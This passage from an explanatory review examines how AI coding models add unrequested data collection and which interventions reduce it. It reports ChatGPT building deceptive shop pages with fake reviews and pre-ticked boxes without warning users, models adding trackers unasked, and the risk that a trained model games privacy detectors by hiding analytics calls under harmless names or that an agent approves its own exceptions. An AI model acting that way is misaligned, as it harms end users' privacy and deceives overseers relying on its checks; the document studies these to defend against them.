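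Only 6 of the 20 pages had a deceptive design in their first version, a lower share than in the larger study of shop components. After the two rounds of changes, all 20 had at least one, and the average was 5 per page, with a maximum of 9. The catalogues averaged 6 and the checkouts 3. The most common deceptive designs were discounts, which were often invented, and layouts that made one choice stand out. Many pages also had made-up testimonials or claimed that an offer would end soon.

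The requests for changes were neutral in tone but stated a business aim, so the first pages are better evidence of what ChatGPT did by default.

Of the 101 deceptive designs on the final pages, 12 belonged to types that can affect personal data:

- **Forced registration (5 cases).** Visitors had to create an account or enrol in something to continue.
- **Disguised sign-up (4 cases).** A customer who completed another step, such as a purchase, also joined a mailing list or service, for example through a box that was already ticked.
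- **Bad defaults (3 cases).** The page started with a setting that favoured the shop. Krauß and colleagues do not describe each case, so some may have had nothing to do with data.

The researchers examined the design of the pages and did not check what data they sent, so the experiment provides no count of trackers.

ChatGPT never warned participants that a finished page was deceptive. The closest it came was telling one participant that a pre-ticked newsletter box, which it had suggested in the same reply, "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In 16 of the 20 conversations, the researchers found no remark from ChatGPT that even hinted at a problem.

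Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. The two dissatisfied participants complained about the look of the page or faults in it. When the researchers asked about morality, nine gave positive ratings, five neutral and six negative. Only four voiced concern about the deceptive designs, such as fake reviews and false urgency. One wrote that the page "attempts to trick the customer into subscribing to the newsletter".

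Some participants noticed a deceptive design and accepted it anyway. One mentioned that their page contained invented reviews but still called the page legitimate. Another was very satisfied because they doubted that anyone could "manipulate the customers further" into signing up. Most participants (17) said that whoever wrote the prompts should be responsible for the page's effects.

Seventeen of the 20 participants rated themselves at least competent in web development, so a lack of web skills doesn't explain the result. But 15 rated themselves as novices or advanced beginners on deceptive design. Similarly, a developer could write good code for years without learning what an analytics script collects.

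Participants knew the shop was invented and had to hand in whatever they made. Some might have removed the fake reviews before publishing a real site. Krauß and colleagues also reused five participants' prompts with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine of the ten final pages had at least one deceptive design, and Claude gave an explicit ethical and legal warning in one conversation. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may give more warnings.

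### Spotting privacy problems

Developers miss many privacy problems even when asked to look for them. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, gave 30 software professionals a written description of a fitness app with ten planted privacy issues. Participants looked for problems for ten minutes using only their own knowledge, then for ten minutes with web search and ten with ChatGPT, in random order.

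Every participant mentioned data collection aloud, and 23 wrote it down as an issue. Half wrote down some form of data minimisation as a remedy. Fewer participants wrote down where the data went. Twenty-seven noticed that the app shared data with outside services, but only 13 wrote this down. Eight mentioned the sharing of location data, and two wrote it down.

Participants added a median of 4.5 new issues or remedies to their lists with ChatGPT, compared with 1.5 with web search. Some pasted in ChatGPT's answers, which were often generic and mentioned the sharing of location data in only 6 of the 30 sessions. A developer who relied on this version of ChatGPT to check an app could easily have missed the same problem.

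Privacy problems were probably easier to notice under these conditions than in ordinary work. The participants knew to look for them and had a plain-English description of what the app did with its data. A developer with a generated app would have to work that out from the code, usually while thinking about something else. But developers may know their own app far better than one they have just read about.

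### What developers say about privacy code

Developers say they are wary of generated code for privacy tasks. *How Are We Doing With Using AI-Based Programming Assistants* (Madampe, Grundy and Arachchilage, 2025) surveyed 51 professional developers about using assistants to write code that meets privacy requirements. The respondents had a median of nine years in the industry, and ChatGPT was their most common assistant.

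| Answer | Developers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the assistant to meet key privacy requirements when they first used it | 33 | 65% |
| Found that it sometimes did so without a request | 20 | 39% |
| Always made an extra effort to check the code for privacy | 27 | 53% |
| Wrote privacy code by hand most of the time | 21 | 41% |
| Never used an assistant to write privacy code | 22 | 43% |
| Expressed distrust or used alternatives | 33 | 65% |

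The survey does not list the tasks developers gave their assistants, but the developers' comments mention customised privacy controls and code that follows the rules of different Australian states. Ten developers said the assistants failed at such tasks, for example because they didn't understand the rules or the needs of the particular program. Five described poor output, such as code with bugs. Eighteen complained about the extra work of checking.

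The figures for distrust and avoidance are hard to interpret. Ten of the 51 respondents never used AI assistants at all, so they may account for some of the 22 who never used them for privacy code. Some of the distrust was about giving sensitive data to the assistant rather than about what it writes. The 53% who reported always checking may be too high a figure, because people are likely to give the responsible answer in a survey about privacy.

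Nine developers wanted assistants to warn them about risks or recommend ways to protect data. One suggested having the assistant detect when code processes sensitive user data. This would help most with data collection that nobody requested, because a developer who asks for a consent form already knows to check it for privacy.

### Security experiments

Researchers have tested developers' judgement more directly in computer security. In a well-known early experiment, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants who used Codex, then an OpenAI code model, wrote significantly less secure code than those without it and were more likely to overestimate its security.

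Results from other experiments are mixed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that Copilot improved security on more complex problems but had no significant effect on simpler ones.

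Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without any AI tool. The tasks were to connect securely to a server and to let an app count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. The researchers told the developers that their programs would be assessed for security, but none was fully secure, with or without Copilot. More developers got the Gmail app working with Copilot (20 of 22) than without it (10 of 22).

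Few participants recognised that their programs were insecure. After each task, the researchers asked participants whether they believed they had solved it securely. Participants said no for 3 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and 8 of the 44 done without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overconfidence seems to be a problem with or without an assistant. Only two people deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot.

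In the Gmail task, the instructions were to obtain an access token, which works like a temporary key to the user's account, but not to store it. Some participants in both groups stored it anyway, always without encryption. The two published examples, one from each group, save tokens to a folder with the same name, so both may come from the same tutorial. One participant asked Copilot for a security review, and it recommended safer storage, but the participant changed nothing.

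These findings apply better to some kinds of excess data handling than to others. Most of the security flaws were missing steps, such as checking the server's identity, much like the storage problems in the generated Android apps. An added tracker is easier to see because it is a visible line of code that may contain a company's name, so developers might notice trackers more often than security flaws.

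### Distrust and acceptance

Developers can distrust generated code and still use a lot of it. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) report in *From Prompting to Verification* that 84% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used or planned to use AI coding tools, but only 33% of developers trusted the tools' accuracy. Using code they distrust is reasonable if developers check it first, but they may mostly check that it works. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues argue in *Insecure by design?* that developers often accept code once it runs and gives the expected result. They also cite interviews in which developers overestimated their ability to catch security flaws.

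A program with an unrequested tracker passes that kind of check. The distrust that Madampe and colleagues found was about code for privacy requirements, and a developer who asks for a bakery website may not think of it as privacy code. Observed behaviour is better evidence than stated distrust, but both experiments that recorded behaviour have a weakness. The shop pages were never going to be published, and the Java tasks were about security rather than privacy. No study has compared what the same developers say about privacy with what they do when a model adds data collection.

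### Whole projects and builders who cannot read code

It is less practical for developers to read all the code when an agent writes a whole project. Fawzy and colleagues cite observational research in which people reviewing AI-generated code tended to scan its overall structure instead of examining the details. Reviewers who do this can easily miss a one-line SDK entry in a build file. Using another model to review the code may not solve the problem, because the models tested on *GDPR-Bench-Android* were much worse at identifying privacy violations in whole files than in single lines.

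It is also unclear whether the person who runs an agent counts as an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that they do if the agent is the author, but that they are reviewing their own work if the agent is only a tool. For privacy, it matters more whether that person knows what data the program needs, and someone who wrote a one-line request may never have thought about it.

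Some people who build software with code models cannot review the code at all. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who do vibe coding, which means describing a program to a model and judging the result mainly by running it. Non-developers, novices and professionals each made up a third of the sample. All three groups had similar views of the code's quality, including its limitations. But about 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it, while the only people who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers also had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong. Of the non-developers, 31.5% had made web or mobile apps this way, so other people may be using some of these programs.

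A builder who can't read code, like the novice in Privacy International's project, can still notice what appears on the screen. They might object to a forced registration form or ask why a weather app wants access to contacts. But they couldn't notice a device ID in a forecast request or a script that records visitors' clicks, because the app looks the same with or without them.

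## Which interventions reduce it?

Adding specific written guidelines to prompts has worked best so far. It cut the number of risky instances in generated Android apps from 219 to zero, although the test was small and the guidelines closely matched the scoring criteria. Cleaning the training corpus mostly protects the owners of leaked keys and does little to reduce patterns such as adding analytics. Training models to write secure code works moderately well, but no one appears to have tried the same approach against trackers. Checks on the finished program can catch a tracker regardless of its origin, if they are designed to detect it.

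### Redacting keys and personal details

BigCode, the open research project behind The Stack and the StarCoder models, trained a small detection model to help clean private details from a code corpus. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the training labels came from 1,399 paid annotators, who marked names, email addresses, passwords, keys and other private details in 12,000 files. BigCode trained its own model because neither pattern rules nor commercial software had worked well enough, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023).

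The detection model then searched the whole corpus, and BigCode replaced most of the details it found with placeholders. The search took 800 hours of GPU time, compared with about 320,000 hours to train the first StarCoder model. These are the detector's results on test files:

| Detail | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| IP addresses | 90% | 94% | 92% |
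| Names | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Passwords | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| Keys | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| Keys, with pattern rules instead | 4% | 49% | 7% |

The governance card gives an overall F1 of 90%, but this is a poor measure of performance on keys, because the test files contained 1,742 email addresses and only 118 keys.

A detector with 81% recall leaves about one key in five in the corpus. Keys that developers have copied into many files are harder to remove completely. If the detector missed each copy independently, it would find every copy of a key in ten files only 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.12).

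BigCode used the same detector for its next model (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024), but that model can still produce real keys. Nie and colleagues gave it 2,400 public files, each with a key cut off after its first few characters, and confirmed at least 311 real keys among its completions. About a third of these were Stripe test keys, which cannot be used to charge anyone.

The redacted corpus probably also contains many analytics account numbers, because BigCode left IDs out of the detector's training. It did so since its annotators had found only 53% of the IDs, and only 51% of what they marked as IDs was correct.

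Even perfect redaction would leave the habit of calling a tracker in place. Here is an invented example:

```javascript
// In the public file
stats.init("9f27c1e08b5d44a3");
stats.identify(user.email);

// In the redacted corpus
stats.init("KEY_REMOVED");
stats.identify(user.email);
```

A model trained on the redacted version cannot leak this key, but it still learns that code of this kind sends the user's email address to an analytics company, and to put in a placeholder for the next developer's key.

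### Removing duplicates

Models reproduce a passage much more often if it appears many times in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as one of the strongest influences on memorisation. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

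BigCode removes duplicate files, including near-duplicates. It breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures how many runs two files share:

similarity = runs in both files / runs in either file

If the similarity is at least 0.7, BigCode treats the files as duplicates. (It estimates the similarity from short summaries of the files, because comparing every pair in full would take too long.)

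This kind of deduplication catches a copied project but not a tag that developers have pasted into many different pages. Suppose two shop pages have 1,000 runs each and share only an analytics tag with 60 runs. Their similarity is 60/1,940, or about 0.03, so both pages stay in the corpus. A model could still see the same tag thousands of times.

Removing repeated passages instead of whole files, as Lee and colleagues did, would catch the tag but not small analytics classes that developers have written in their own words. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* shows why this limitation matters. The researchers compared models trained on certain functions with earlier versions that had seen them less or not at all. They ran the original and generated functions on the same inputs to see whether they behaved alike.

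For 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and language, the model wrote substantially different code with the same behaviour, which its earlier version could not reproduce. This happened more often for functions with many similar variants in the corpus. The researchers suggest removing code that duplicates the behaviour of other code, even if the text differs. For analytics code, this would begin to reduce how often models add analytics at all, as well as how often they copy existing code.

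### Filtering out the practice itself

The best evidence for filtering is still the retraining experiment by Improta and colleagues, in which removing only 5.8% of the training examples more than halved the share of flawed functions. But the experiment filtered data only for the last stage of training a small model, and filtering the much larger corpus behind a commercial model could have a different effect.

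Xia and Alalfi ran a similar experiment, but it provides less evidence than their abstract suggests. They tested five prompts, and most of the resulting code did not work, so they could not judge its security. They call their own evidence weak.

Filtering training data can also make a model worse. In *SantaCoder* (2023), BigCode kept only code from repositories with enough GitHub stars, and the model did worse on every benchmark. By contrast, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which a model wrote more correct code after researchers removed training examples that did not compile. Filters seem to work better when they target a specific defect than when they use a rough sign of quality, such as stars.

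Analytics code is hard to filter out of training data because much of it is legitimate. Developers need models that can write visit counters, crash reporting and consent banners. Deleting every file that names a tracker would also delete code that protects people from trackers. For example, a filter for AppsFlyer and Vungle would remove the Android backup rules that exclude those companies' files, and those rules are some of the best examples of careful data handling.

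A better filter would remove only code that collects data a program does not need. That requires analyzing the whole project to determine which data the program needs, and the models tested on *GDPR-Bench-Android* did poorly even on single files.

Some existing filters probably remove tracking code by accident. For StarCoder, BigCode kept a web page only if its visible text made up at least 20% of the HTML and was at least 100 characters long. Its filters cut the number of HTML files from 9.5 million to 3.3 million. Pages full of scripts probably failed more often, but BigCode did not count trackers before and after filtering.

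### Limiting or erasing what a model remembers

Differentially private training limits how much a model can learn from any one example. The training software caps each example's effect on the model and adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee for any possible result is:

probability with the example ≤ exp(ε) × probability without it

In differentially private training, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that this training reduced memorisation in code models without significantly affecting whether their code worked. *PrivCode* (2025) warns that the noise it adds can seriously degrade large models. *PrivCode* therefore trains a first model privately, uses it to generate synthetic code, and trains a stronger model on that code.

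Differentially private training protects a key that appears in one file, but it doesn't stop a model from learning a pattern that appears in thousands. Together, *k* examples can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to exp(*k*ε). If ε is 1, that limit is about 2.7 for one example and about 22,000 for ten. The method is meant to let models learn common patterns, such as loading an analytics script.

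Unlearning is meant to remove information from a trained model, which takes much less compute than retraining without it. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) does this by training the model on plausible false details about a person, so that the real ones no longer stand out. A few false examples are enough because the real details are rare in the training data. Standard analytics code is common, so overwriting it would probably take many more examples and could damage the model's ability to write analytics code on request.

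### Training models towards secure code

Further training can change habits directly, since developers can reward the behaviour they want. The work closest to this subject is about security.

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied why coding agents write programs that work but are insecure. They found that Qwen 3.5 35B, the weaker and less secure agent, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test effectively for security risks that the request did not mention. They then trained Qwen on 1,648 examples of writing code, listing hidden security requirements or writing security tests.

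They tried two versions of a second training stage. One gave the agent a score of 1 if its program passed both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests, and a negative score if it passed neither. The other trained the agent to imitate a copy of itself that had received hints about the security risk. These are the results on tasks held out from training, using the version with the better security result for each:

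| Task | Working programs, before and after | Working and secure programs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a new web application (scores) | 33.7%, 51.0% | 18.5%, 33.9% |
| Adding a feature to an existing project (hints) | 58.3%, 60.0% | 13.3%, 15.3% |

For new applications, the share of working programs that were also secure rose from 55% to 67%, but the improvement for existing projects was small. On a separate benchmark of existing projects, however, the hints version raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 7.7% to 19.2% on 78 tasks with types of weakness absent from its training. The trained models also did better on ordinary programming tasks.

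This is encouraging for privacy, because an unnecessary device ID is also a problem that the request does not mention. An agent that has learned to check for what could go wrong may be more likely to notice it. But Wang and colleagues did not test this, and a working program with an added tracker would still pass their tests.

Some earlier methods made models safer mainly by making them worse at programming. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, measured this with an effective safety rate. For each of *N* programs, *f* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the program works, and *s* is 1 if it is secure and 0 otherwise:

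effective safety rate = Σ *f*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / *N*

A secure program that does nothing counts as zero toward the rate. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate was 32.5% before security training. Two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, lowered it to about 20%, while the new method raised it to 35.8%. With the new method, the average score for working code fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.3%.

Wu and colleagues avoided empty programs by penalising answers much shorter than the model's original ones. Training against trackers would need a similar safeguard, because an empty website contains no trackers. It would also need a way to score each program. Wu and colleagues used large public collections of vulnerable code to train a model to judge security, because ordinary code scanners are slow, cover a limited set of problems and often need code that compiles. There seems to be no similarly large set of examples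 of code that gathers excess data, but a test that records a program's network connections could provide part of the score.

Further training seems to improve security more reliably than prompting. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), it removed the most weaknesses and introduced the fewest new ones.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and re-tested many of the techniques. The security techniques reduced the number of problems that detectors found far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. A model can learn to satisfy a detector without removing the problem. With trackers, for example, it might move an analytics call into a class with a harmless name.

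### The guideline rerun

Liao and colleagues wrote 31 coding guidelines based on their study of popular Android apps. They added these to their original 30 prompts and ran the four systems again. This time, none produced a risky instance in any of the ten categories.

One guideline is to avoid identifiers that stay the same on a device, unless the app needs one, and to use temporary ones instead. This is how it might change an app that labels its requests to a server:

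```kotlin
// Without the guideline
val clientId = Settings.Secure.getString(
    contentResolver, Settings.Secure.ANDROID_ID)

// With the guideline
val clientId = UUID.randomUUID().toString()
```

With the guideline, this line generates a new random value each time it runs. If the app runs it once per launch, the server can still group the requests from one session but cannot use the value to link Monday's session to Friday's. The change works only if the app does not save and reuse the value.

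The result is good evidence that models can follow detailed privacy instructions. There are several reasons to doubt that the problem would disappear in ordinary use:

- **The guidelines match the scoring.** Both come from the same ten categories. For example, one guideline tells the model to write backup rules, and the detector checks whether there are any. In effect, the models had seen the marking scheme.
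- **The sample is small.** Zero cases in 30 apps is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% for each system. The detectors also miss some cases, so the true rate could be higher.
- **The apps may not have worked.** Liao and colleagues report no check that the apps still did what the prompts asked. An app that never stores anything cannot store it badly, and a weather app could avoid every location problem by leaving out the user's location.
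- **There was no comparison with simpler instructions.** A single sentence about privacy might have fixed some of the problems, so it is unclear how much the 31 guidelines added.

The guidelines also barely address whether to add a tracker. They discourage sending device IDs and reusing data for advertising or analytics, but none prohibits adding an analytics SDK that nobody asked for, so a model could follow them all and still add a third-party visit counter.

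A stronger test would give models guidelines for five of the categories and score them on the other five. It would also run the apps to see whether they worked, and include a short, general privacy instruction for comparison.

General instructions have done much worse in other studies. In *Broken by Default*, asking for secure code helped only slightly overall and had no measurable effect on memory allocation tasks. The values-centred prompt for shop components brought no clear improvement either. These studies cover different problems and models, but they suggest that precise rules work better than broad aims.

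Guidelines are easy to use because a developer can save them in an agent's file of standing rules, but they may have side effects. Wang and colleagues found that security hints sometimes made a model prioritize security over working code. Kadam found that general instructions about code quality increased the number of maintenance problems in every model tested. Anyone who adopts the Android guidelines should therefore test the resulting apps as well as scan them.

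### Checks in the build pipeline

A build pipeline runs automatically whenever someone changes a project, usually building the program, testing it and, if the tests pass, publishing it. Adding privacy checks to the pipeline means the project does not depend on a reviewer noticing one line of tracking code in a large change.

**Privacy scanners** use the same pattern rules and data-flow analysis as the researchers' detectors. Those in the Android study took an average of about six minutes per popular app, and a newly generated app is usually much smaller. Most of their findings were correct, but FlowDroid misses many leaks, so an app may still leak data even if the scan finds nothing.

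**Dependency rules** control which outside packages a project may use. The pipeline compares the project's packages before and after a change and stops if a new one hasn't been approved. This would catch an agent that added PostHog while setting up feature flags. The check should cover every installed package, because one package can bring in others. It would still miss a tracking tag pasted into a web page or tracking code the model wrote itself.

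Blocking the domains of known trackers stops a program from contacting them. A website can also send browsers a Content Security Policy, which lists the only addresses a page may load scripts from or send data to. This is stricter than blocking known trackers because it also blocks new ones. Neither method helps if the page sends data to the site's own server, which could then pass it to another company.

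**Traffic tests** run the program and record where it connects. For a bakery website, the central part of the test could look like this:

```python
approved = {"bakery.example", "maps.example"}
contacted = record_connections("https://test.bakery.example")
unexpected = contacted - approved

assert not unexpected, f"Unapproved addresses: {unexpected}"
```

The function in the second line would open every page in an automated browser and return the addresses the browser contacted. If the model had added a standard Google Analytics tag, the test would fail even with a placeholder account number, because the browser would still download the script from Google. To catch a device ID in a forecast request, the test would also have to examine what the program sends.

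Timing also mattered in the study of Android consent banners, so a useful test should check what the code does both before the user answers a consent banner and after they refuse.

No one seems to have published measurements of how well dependency rules, blocked domains or traffic tests catch unrequested tracking in generated code. They should work well for common trackers on small websites, because those trackers use known packages and addresses. Their main drawback is maintenance, since someone has to approve each legitimate new service. Changes to the lists should need a person's approval so that an agent can't approve its own exceptions.

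When a check fails, the pipeline can send the problem back to the agent, but the fix may introduce new faults. In Kadam's tests, repeatedly asking models to fix a scanner's findings reduced their number, but another model rated the resulting code lower. On one older benchmark, the share of correct programs fell by up to 9.9 percentage points, though this did not happen on newer problems. The pipeline should therefore rerun all the functional tests after each fix.

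Another option is to generate several versions of a program and keep the one with the fewest problems. Of the 66 techniques that Kadam compared directly with this approach, only one clearly did better, and that result could be chance. Generating several versions works best for problems that appear occasionally. Suppose a model adds a tracker to 20% of its websites. If a developer generates four versions and they are independent, all four will contain a tracker only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But three of the four systems in the Android study left backup unrestricted in 28 of 30 apps. At that rate, all four versions would have the problem 76% of the time, and the developer would do better to state the rule in the prompt.

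### Matching the intervention to the source

An intervention can work against one source of tracking but fail against another, so this table shows what each could plausibly do about the five sources discussed earlier. Most entries are judgements based on how the interventions work, because few studies have tested them on tracking.

| Intervention | Memorised passage | Learned habit | Platform default | Aims in the prompt | Project instructions or files |
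|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes most private details | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Removing duplicates | Makes copying less likely | Small effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Filtering out tracking code | Removes many passages | Probably weakens it | No effect | May weaken the response | No effect |
| Private training or unlearning | Protects rare details | Small effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
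| Further training | Could discourage copying | Could weaken it | Could teach safer settings | Could teach restraint | Could teach the agent to question them |
| Specific guidelines | May prevent its use | Worked in the Android test | Worked for Android backup | Untested | May conflict with them |
| Scanners and dependency rules | Catch known trackers | Catch known patterns | Catch missing settings if a rule exists | Catch known patterns | Catch known patterns |
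| Traffic tests | Catch unexpected connections | Catch unexpected connections | Catch them if the test uses the real platform | Catch unexpected connections | Catch unexpected connections |

Only a company that trains models can use the methods in the first four rows, and those methods have little effect on anything that enters through the prompt, the project or the platform. Most developers can use only guidelines and checks, which complement each other. Guidelines can prevent a missing deletion rule, which no traffic test would reveal, and a traffic test can catch a tracker that an agent added despite the guidelines.

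Developers should run the traffic test again on the published site, because a hosting company can add its own visit counter after the source code has passed every check.
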